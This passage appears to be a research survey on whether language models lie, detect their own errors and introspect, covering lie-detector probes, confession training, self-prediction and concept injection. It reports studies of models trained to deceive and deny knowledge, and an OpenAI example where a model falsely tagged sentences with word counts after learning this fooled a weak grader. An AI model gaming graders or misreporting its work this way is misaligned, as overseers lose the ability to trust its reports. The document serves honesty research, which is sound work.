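The last column is close to the one before it because the probes are nearly always right. Ait Hou and colleagues point out that multiplying a probe's accuracy by the model's error rate predicts the overlap to within two percentage points. For OLMo, this gives 0.962 × 0.698, or 67.1%. The detector would therefore rank OLMo as the least honest of the seven models and Qwen 72B as the most honest, when they actually differ in how well they count. MASK was designed to avoid this confusion between honesty and accuracy.

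Real lies would be hard to find among so many false alarms. If 1% of OLMo's answers were lies and the detector caught all of them but also flagged 66.5% of the other answers, only about 1.5% of the flagged answers would be lies. At Qwen 72B's false-alarm rate, the figure would be about 9%.

The same kind of gap is useful for finding errors. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) studies models that count objects in images. It trains one probe on the true count and another on the model's answer, then uses disagreement between the probes to predict wrong answers, without assuming any motive for them.

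More recent models contradict themselves within a single reply. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5 listed the objects in an image and also gave a total. The length of GPT-6.1's lists was off by an average of 0.04 objects, but its stated totals were off by 7.78. For Sonnet 5.5, the errors were 0.02 and 10.48. If the list shows what the model believes, the total contradicts that belief. It would be a strange lie, though, because any reader could expose it by counting the items in the list.

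### Is an encoded count a belief?

The false-alarm calculation assumes that a miscount isn't a lie. Someone could object that OLMo believed the right count and said something else. Ren and colleagues cite encoded information as a reason to credit models with beliefs, including the example of a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, whose activations represent the state of the board. If that representation is evidence of a belief about the board, an encoded list length could be evidence of a belief about the list. People also say the wrong number by a slip of the tongue, and no one doubts that they knew the right one.

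A belief is supposed to guide what its holder says and does. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that believes Paris is the capital of France. It will name Paris when asked for the capital, and give directions to Paris when someone asks how to get to the capital. The list count that can be read from a model's internal state doesn't seem to work this way. Dai and Fan could edit such a count at the final token with almost no effect on the answer. The model also gives the wrong number when nobody is pressuring it, so by MASK's criterion that number is its belief.

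The activations also encode more than one candidate count. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a second set of probes to predict the number the model was about to give. When the model answered wrongly, these probes were right 40% to 76% of the time, compared with 85% to 96% for the probes trained to predict the true count. Researchers who build a detector that treats the true count as the model's belief are choosing between two numbers that probes can read, and they can do so only because they already know the right answer.

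A count encoded in a model is more plausibly a belief if editing it changes the model's behaviour, as it does for Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks. For the list counts, it is safer to say only that the model encodes them. Even if they were beliefs, a miscount would be a lie only under a definition that doesn't require intent, which some researchers use.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain confident errors without assuming any intention to mislead. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to answer only if it knew. The model answered "2" or "3" in all ten attempts, though the word has one D. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 7. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, counted reliably.

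Kalai and colleagues classify miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK as a case of a poor model, and mention tokenization as one difficulty that reasoning overcomes. In the split they give, D/EEP/SEE/K, the only D is its own token. The model still has to rule out a D in the other three tokens, but the letter it has to count isn't part of a longer token.

Tokenization also can't explain why the model answered when the instruction allowed it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who train models to do well on such tests also train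 them to guess.

They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model with a 40% chance of being right about "strawberry" would lose five points on average by answering, so it should abstain. The rule works only if the model can estimate its own chances. A model with a strong habit of answering "two" might be both confident and wrong.

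Whether such a guess is dishonest depends on the definition. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) puts false confidence and feigned confidence in the same category of misleading behaviour, but calls the behaviour strategic only when it serves a goal. *AI Deception* (2025) would treat some hallucinations as deception without inferring intent, if they form a reproducible pattern that optimization has favoured. By that reasoning, guesses that are rewarded in training are closer to deception than a miscount that benefits nobody.

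The four standards don't cover this problem, because a guess presented as fact can match the neutral answer and the probe, and it needn't mention a check. A reader is unlikely to notice it from the wording. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. Using hedges to tell wrong answers from right ones gave a score of only 0.56, where random guessing gives 0.5.

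### Lie detectors and innocent mistakes

Researchers often test lie detectors on models they have fine-tuned to make false statements. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that such a model may not be lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may still believe otherwise, may have come to believe the claim, or may have learned it as a reflex. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and do not require intent. They found limited evidence of this disbelief in seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive.

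Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to deny information that appears in their chains of thought. One of them reasons that the user is female and uses feminine word forms when it translates into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then tested four lie detectors. They scored each by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers correctly identified. Guessing scores 0.5. Two kinds of probe and a classifier based on answer probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the models to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie. The fourth detector, a language model that read the chains of thought, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose chains of thought revealed the belief.

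The prompted half of this test contains no honest mistakes about facts, because Cooney and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) likewise discarded questions that a model got wrong in its normal role. This filtering makes sense for collecting clear examples of lies. But a detector can do well on such a test by recognising false statements of any kind, even if it would also flag a miscount as a lie.

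At least one leading detector works much like this. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to detect lies by models of 27 to 120 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI, which led for most of the contest, used a smaller model as a judge. The judge answers the question itself without seeing the suspect model's reply. It also breaks the reply into separate claims. It then decides whether the reply is deceptive, with instructions to treat a single confident falsehood as enough. This method scored 0.926 without access to activations, where 1 means perfect separation of lies from honest replies and 0.5 means guessing.

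Such a judge would report deception in "strawberry has two r's" if it counted the letters correctly. If it also counted two, it would not flag the mistake, and it might flag a model that correctly answered "three". EleutherAI acknowledges that it is reasonable to question how far this counts as lie detection. The method fits the contest because the lies there often involved facts that the judge could check.

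Probes have a different weakness, which could make them miss some innocent errors and flag others. Von Klinski and colleagues asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared a right answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the existing probes scored below 0.4 at telling true from false in such pairs, far worse than guessing. The probes had apparently learned to detect whether a reply followed instructions, so they could classify a correctly formatted miscount as honest. A new probe, trained on examples where truth and instruction-following conflict, separated these pairs perfectly.

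Instructions distort other results too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions could tell the instructions apart even when the reply contained no claim that could be true or false. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector that was nearly perfect when the model was instructed to deceive, but scored only between 0.53 and 0.72 when the model deceived without being asked.

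Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, note that older benchmarks mixed up lack of knowledge with deception. They tested probes on several kinds of lie, including cases where Mistral Small 3.1 denied knowing how to do something dangerous. A standard linear probe scored about 0.13 on these denials, so it usually ranked the lies as more honest than the truthful replies. A probe trained on the same kind of case reached about 0.95, which shows that the activations did contain a usable difference, but the standard probe had learned a different one that did not suit this task.

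List counting would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could collect two groups of eleven-item lists. In the first, Qwen 32B answers "12" by mistake. In the second, it answers "11" when asked neutrally but "12" when the prompt gives it a reason to exaggerate. Because the false answer is the same in both groups, a detector that separated them couldn't be relying on falsehood alone. The prompts for the mistakes would need to be equally long and contain a similar story, or the detector might just pick up on the motive in the text.

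### Training models to confess

A developer can also train a model to report its own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating does not reduce the reward the model gained by it.

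Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI defines this rate as a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations.

In one of the published examples, a user asked for a letter from a chef in which the sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as though it had counted. In its confession, it reported that it had added these labels and that the sentences didn't have the required lengths. OpenAI published the letter in translation, so readers can't check the counts.

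This example fails the fourth standard more clearly than most false claims of checking, because the model had written that its counts might be inexact. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the experiment deliberately used a weak model to grade the answers, and that this grader was bad at counting. During training, the model learned that labels could fool the grader. The grader got worse at spotting wrong lengths, but the confessions, which the same weak model graded, became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

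Barak and colleagues think this happened because an honest admission is easier to produce and verify than a convincing lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward than trying. A lie in the confession might also work half the time, but if an honest admission convinces the grader more often than that, admitting the truth earns more. Pointing to one sentence with the wrong word count also takes less work than checking the whole letter.

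The argument depends on the model having noticed the failure. OpenAI says nearly all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't recognised, and Barak and colleagues likewise found that models confess less reliably to genuine confusion than to intentional misbehaviour. A model that answers "two" from habit, and would do so again, has not recognised a mistake it could confess. It would sincerely report that it followed the instructions, and a grader could find the error only by counting the r's. If the model spelled out the word while writing its confession, it might discover the mistake, but the confession would then improve because the model had recounted, not because it had become more honest.

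## Predicting one's own answers and settings

A model that finds its mistake by recounting the letters is rereading the text, which any outsider could do. Claims that models introspect need stronger evidence, showing that a model has privileged access, which means it can use information about itself that an outside observer cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) compares this access to hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or your words.

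A model can report correctly on itself without privileged access. GPT-4o can correctly say that it is GPT-4o, but Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) note in *Looking Inward* that it probably learned this in fine-tuning or read it in its prompt. A model that says it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers may have received a lot of negative feedback on such problems, and another model given the same feedback could draw the same conclusion. A test of privileged access therefore has to compare the model with an outsider that has the same evidence.

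### Self-prediction against an outsider

Binder and colleagues built such a test from hypothetical questions. One of them gives a model the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asks for the second character of its continuation. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". To find out what the model would write, the researchers give it the original prompt in a separate conversation, with the temperature at zero. They don't allow a chain of thought for the prediction. The comparison has three steps:

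1. Fine-tune one model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, on about 30,000 questions about its own answers.
2. Fine-tune a second model, such as GPT-4o, on the same questions about Llama's answers.
3. Ask both models about Llama's answers to six kinds of prompt that did not appear in the training.

Llama predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's answers with 36.6% accuracy. Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, so the result can't simply reflect which is more capable. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 training examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

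In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it on questions about its new behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%, but some of the rise probably came from the model learning to answer rather than refuse. Untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and the researchers counted refusals as errors.

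Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. In the example, the middle layers would work out the continuation "Fuji", and later layers would extract the "u". This would explain why models failed at questions about long answers, such as how many words they would write or what they would name a story's main character. A model can't compute a whole story before it produces the first token of its prediction.

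The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer after the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Both models could evidently learn that Llama tends to give in.

### When the prediction is a letter

Four of the properties in Binder and colleagues' test concern letters: the first, second and third characters of the answer, and whether it starts with a vowel. The others concern whole words, even and odd numbers, multiple-choice options and ethical preferences.

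On the letter questions, a model can correctly predict its answer, such as "Fuji", but retrieve the wrong second letter, which the test counts as a failure of self-knowledge. Hiraoka and Inui found that later letters are harder to recover than the first, so these errors should be most common on questions about the second and third characters.

Such errors can hide a real advantage. Suppose a model predicts its own answer correctly 50% of the time, and names the right letter in 60% of those cases. Ignoring lucky guesses, it scores 30%, the same as another model that predicts the answer 30% of the time and always names the right letter. Something similar may have happened with GPT-3.5, whose advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points. Binder and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 struggled with several properties, including the second character, and that this could explain why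 more capable models did better at predicting it.

A model can also predict a letter correctly by luck. If it expects to answer "cat" but answers "bat", it will still get the second character right. Another model predicting the same answer can benefit from the same luck, so these matches raise both scores without giving either model an advantage.

Spelling ability is unlikely to explain the main result. A better speller would be more accurate at predicting both models, but Llama and GPT-4o each outperformed the other only when predicting itself. This advantage also held for most of the properties, including ones that require no spelling.

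Tokenization can cause a second problem. An answer usually starts without a leading space, so the tokenizer may split off the first letter of its first word, as it does with "dictionary". The answer's second character is then in the second token, which the model would not normally predict until it had written the first. Looking ahead is hard even when no spelling is involved. After training, GPT-4o still predicted the third word of its answers no better than if it had always guessed the most common one.

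As a simple control, researchers could measure the spelling errors separately by giving each model the actual answer and asking for its second character under the same conditions. They could then count only the questions where both models name that character correctly.

### Grammar judgements and near-identical models

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides which one is predicting itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a fair comparison needs outside models that closely resemble the target. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and no special training. Some were nearly identical, such as versions of OLMo 2 that differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

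The researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences, one grammatical and one not, in two ways. The direct measure comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences:

Δ_direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The second measure compared the probabilities of the two possible replies to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model uses its own probabilities when it replies, its replies should match those probabilities better than they match a similar model's.

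On the 294 sentence pairs on which some models disagreed, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of very similar models. The same was true when the models chose between two possible next words, even in random word sequences with no correct answer.

Very similar models are difficult to compare, though, because a reply that follows one model's probabilities will match the other's almost as well. The poor match between the replies and a model's own probabilities is stronger evidence. For grammar, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, although both the replies and the probabilities usually favored the grammatical sentence. The models therefore seem to judge grammar partly through a different process from the one they use to produce sentences.

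The questions were also about English, so a model can answer them from what it has learned about grammar. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model could report its own probabilities.

The study is consistent with Binder and colleagues, whose models also predicted themselves poorly before training. But training doesn't always give a model an advantage in predicting itself. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained to judge claims about how their own answers would change if circumstances changed. Both improved substantially, but each judged claims about itself no better than the other model did after training on the same data. This may be because both are much smaller than Llama 70B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but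 is neither universal nor reliable.

### Inferring the temperature

Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, seems to be a clean test of introspection because people have no equivalent that a model could imitate. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use it to defend a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report.

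They first give an example that does not meet this definition. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which it said included reading the poem aloud several times. Nothing connects this description to what the model did, and people often give similar descriptions of how they write poems.

Comșa and Shanahan then asked an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "HIGH". They count this as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer. They chose these examples to illustrate a concept and acknowledge that the model's judgement was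 not always accurate.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now report a fever, and the fever helped cause the report, but reading a thermometer isn't introspection. Song and colleagues propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

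They repeated the elephant test on two GPT and two Gemini models at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, but varied the instructions. They asked the models to write a sentence, a "factual" sentence or a "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft). After a crazy sentence the models almost always reported a high temperature, and after a factual one a low temperature, whatever the real setting was.

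In a second experiment, each model also judged the temperature used for sentences that it or another model had written earlier. Models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and overall accuracy was no better than guessing. This makes it hard to argue that the reports meet even the lightweight definition, which requires them to be accurate.

A model could in principle infer its temperature from better evidence than style. The activations at each position contain a provisional prediction of the next token, and much of this information is available at later positions. If the text keeps continuing with tokens to which the model gave low probability, the temperature is probably high. Someone who has only the text can't make this comparison. A model that made it would recognise a low temperature even when instructed to write a crazy sentence, because the tokens would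 be likely given that instruction. The results suggest that the tested models didn't use this evidence.

Self-prediction could fail Song and colleagues' definition even where a model predicts itself better than any other model can. Anyone who wants to know what Llama would answer can give it the prompt, which takes about as much computation as asking it to predict its answer. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their task has no practical use for this reason. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged access.

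### Labels from a model's own activations

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tested reports about activations directly. They borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people watch a live measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. Their test of reporting works as follows:

1. Run a model on sentences that describe moral or immoral acts in the first person, and average its activations over each sentence.
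2. Choose one direction in the space of activations and label each sentence 1 or 0, depending on where it falls along that direction.
3. Show the model a series of sentences with their labels, then ask it to label a new sentence.

Llama 3.1 8B improved as it saw more examples. It did best on the direction that separates moral from immoral sentences. It also learned directions without an obvious meaning, especially those that account for much of the variation in its activations. Li and colleagues conclude that the model can monitor a small part of its internal activity.

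The labels come from activations, but a model may be able to predict them without using its activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives two sentences from the same collection, one about telling a crying baby "I loved her" and the other "I hated her". A reader who saw enough such pairs with different labels would guess that the labels are about morality and could label new sentences without knowing anything about the model.

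Singh and colleagues tested this for the directions without an obvious meaning by training simple classifiers on the embeddings of each sentence's tokens, taken before any layer had processed them. With the same number of examples, these classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. The embeddings depend only on which tokens are in the text, so the model's success is not evidence of privileged access.

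They also shuffled the moral labels before using them to find a direction. The new direction still produced labels from the model's activations, but these no longer corresponded to morality. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. This shows how much the original result depended on meaning, but it doesn't rule out that the model has access to its activations. An arbitrary direction may be too hard to learn from examples, and Li and colleagues had already found that some directions are much harder than others.

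The same objection applies to *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). In that study, models read a false claim, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and predicted labels for how strongly their activations favoured the false answer or the true one. Singh and colleagues matched or beat the models' accuracy with classifiers given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". They suspect the classifiers use simple properties, such as how common a name is.

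Li and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations by writing sentences that shifted those activations in a requested direction. But a model asked to imitate the moral examples can do so just by writing a moral sentence. Aoki and colleagues removed this option by making four Llama and Qwen models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score calculated from its activations and an instruction to maximise it, but no explanation of what the score measured.

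In the main sentiment test, the activations became more positive over time whether the score rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or was random. Some differences between the conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across models and datasets. The task is hard because the model has to discover by trial and error how to change the score without changing its words. The result is therefore better evidence against the earlier claim than against control in general. A follow-up from October, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), separates choosing suitable sentences from changing how the model processes a sentence, regardless of who wrote the sentence, and finds some control, though it is limited.

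Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access would not be enough for introspection. A model that classifies the sentiment of a review uses its own activations, but this does not count as introspection because the report is about the review. They would also require the model to represent something about its own states. Accuracy alone can't establish this, even in experiments where researchers plant a concept in the activations so that the text gives no clue.

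### Reporting learned preferences

The best positive evidence concerns preferences that researchers themselves put into a model. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters, each with a particular kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. Each attribute has a random weight w between −100 and 100, and the character picks the option with the higher total

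w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where the x's are the option's attributes on a common scale. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character but never showed them the weights. They then estimated the weights each model was using from its choices between new options, and asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute. The table gives the correlations.

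| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights used and weights intended | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights reported and used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights reported and used, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights reported by the original model and used by the fine-tuned one | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row rules out common sense as the explanation. The original models had not learned the random weights, and their guesses were almost unrelated to the weights. The fine-tuned models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because none were in the context. Training on correct reports also improved reports about other characters, and even about preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models. For those preferences, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

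Whether this is privileged access depends on what the outsider may see. Someone who saw only the conversation in which the model reports its weights couldn't work them out, but someone with the 50 training choices could estimate them with a standard regression, which is how Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights the models used. Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection excludes facts that follow from the training data, so these reports would not meet it. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's preferences, without any link between those descriptions and how the models choose.

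Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for such a link in open models. After 1,000 steps of training on choices, Qwen3 32B chose well (a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights) but described its preferences poorly (0.25 with the weights it used). After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included reports. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models in the same family also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

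The accurate version of Qwen3 32B stored its preferences five to six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. This makes sense if the model already has layers that put such information into words, since it could then report only preferences stored before those layers. Atkinson and colleagues tested this idea on Qwen3 14B, which had learned to choose well but not to report accurately. They trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, which forced it to store the preferences early, and its reports became much more accurate.

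They then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on a new character, and measured which of the newly trained parts mattered for choosing and which for reporting. These parts overlapped more in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones, with average cosine similarities of 0.34 and 0.08. Such a difference could help identify trustworthy reports without checking their content. But all the accurate models started from the 3,000-step version and all the inaccurate ones from the 1,000-step version, so the longer training might explain the difference instead. Comparing accurate and inaccurate models that started from the same version would help settle this.

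## Detecting a concept planted in the model's activations

Plunkett and colleagues trained preferences into a model and then asked it about them. Researchers can also plant a concept directly in a model's activations while it answers a question, and ask whether it detects one. The text stays the same, so no one could tell from the question alone that anything had changed. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran this test on nine Claude models at Anthropic. The two best, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, reported the planted concept and named it correctly about 20% of the time, and never reported one when none was planted. Other researchers have found similar behaviour in open models but disagree about whether it amounts to introspection.

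### How the test works

Lindsey calls the technique concept injection. For the concept "bread", it has three steps:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, at the last token before the answer.
2. Do the same for 100 other words and subtract their average. The result is a vector for whatever is specific to bread.
3. In a new conversation, add this vector to the residual stream at the same layer.

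In symbols, the last step is

h′ = h + α · v

where h is the residual stream at that layer, v is the vector for the concept and α is the strength of the injection.

In the new conversation, Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. He then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues throughout the answer. Control trials use the same words without an injection.

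Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the answers. To succeed, an answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought, and name the right concept or a closely related one. It also had to report the thought before or while naming the concept. An injection makes a model more likely to write about the concept, so a model that named the concept first could have inferred the injection from its own words. One answer from Opus 4.1 fails under this rule because it denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and only then reported an injected thought.

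Injections worked best at a layer about two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.1. The model often failed to report weak injections, and the concept dominated the answer when the injection was too strong. Lindsey tried many combinations of layer and strength with 50 trials each, so the best combination's 20% rate may be partly luck. But the rate was similar, at 18%, with a second prompt that let the model talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. With that prompt, the model could mention the concept without reporting an injection.

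### Success rates and false alarms

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test on two of the largest open models, using 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, used 500 concepts and worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. For Qwen and Llama, the table gives the highest rate at any layer.

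| Model | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | not given | about 20% | 0% |
| Seven older Claude models | not given | lower | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B before chat training | about 40% | not given | 42.3% |

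The rows are only roughly comparable. For example, Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent answers out of their rates, while Lindsey counted them as failures. Gemma's rate also depends heavily on injection strength. The table gives its rate for a fairly weak injection, and at twice that strength the model reported about 39% of injections. The Claude models date from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic has released much stronger ones since.

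The last row shows why the control trials matter. Before chat training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its answers gave no indication of whether a concept had been injected.

The result also depends on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%. Only 2 of the 50 answers seemed to reflect the injected concept.

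### Did you mean to say that?

Another of Lindsey's experiments concerns the model's own context. Software for chat models often lets a user write part of the model's answer. Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model normally called it an accident.

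The model could have worked out from the text alone that it hadn't meant to say "bread", since the word had nothing to do with the sentence. To find out whether it also used its earlier activations, Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the inserted answer. The model then claimed more often that it had meant to say the word. Injecting another word's vector did not have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the answer. The model's report therefore depended partly on what its activations had contained before the word appeared.

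The report was still false, because Lindsey had written the word. The model also made up reasons why bread had come to mind. The internal state itself was misleading, as it was when "@@" disrupted Claude 3.5 Haiku's line count.

The best layer for this experiment was just past halfway through the model, earlier than the best layer for reporting injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

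### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey proposes four criteria that a model's description of its internal state must meet to show what he calls introspective awareness.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The description is true. | The model claims knowledge it lacks. |
| Grounding | A different internal state would have led to a different description. | The model correctly calls itself a language model because it learned to in training. |
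| Internality | The state affects the description directly, without passing through text the model has written. | The model writes several sentences about bread, then infers that it is preoccupied with bread. |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state as its own before describing it. | The model begins "I am thinking about" and an injection makes "love" the likeliest next word. |

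The injection test addresses the first three criteria directly. Lindsey knows which concept he injected, so he can check accuracy. Comparing trials with and without an injection tests grounding, and the rule about when the model names the concept is meant to ensure internality. These checks cover only whether the model detects an injection and names the right concept. Opus 4.1 often added details that nobody can verify, such as that a thought felt "artificially placed".

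Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. A vector for "bread" should by itself make a model say "bread", not "yes, I detect an injected thought", so something in the model must turn an unexpected concept into a positive answer. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the model registers the concept as unusual.

Singh and colleagues reply that a much simpler process could do the same. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. It would detect many injections accurately without representing anything about its own states.

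### Suggesting the concept in the prompt

Singh and colleagues also object that Lindsey's trials include only injections and undisturbed controls. A model could tell these apart by detecting that something is odd, without detecting that its activations have changed. They therefore added trials with no injection, in which the prompt opens with lines urging the model to talk about a concept, such as "You can't stop thinking about [concept]". The table shows how often three of their five open models reported an injected thought.

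| Model | No change | Injection | Prompt only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection over four times as often when the concept came from the prompt as when researchers had injected it. Lindsey's result replicated in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, but both models also reported injections in many trials where the concept was only in the prompt. Qwen 2.5 72B was the only model that rarely made this mistake, but it also never reported a real injection.

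These mistakes are partly a matter of wording. The models could choose only between an injected thought and no injected thought, and someone who tells a model that it can't stop thinking about olives has, in an ordinary sense, put a thought into its mind. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a second version with a third option, manipulation of the prompt. The models still failed to separate the two kinds of interference. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

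| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Prompt manipulation | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama reported an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after a manipulated prompt, so its answers were somewhat informative. It did worst on the manipulated prompts, recognising only 27.7% of them, barely more than the 22.3% of untouched prompts it wrongly called manipulated. It could have recognised every manipulated prompt by reading the lines at the start. Because these errors were failures to report visible text, they provide little evidence about the model's access to its activations.

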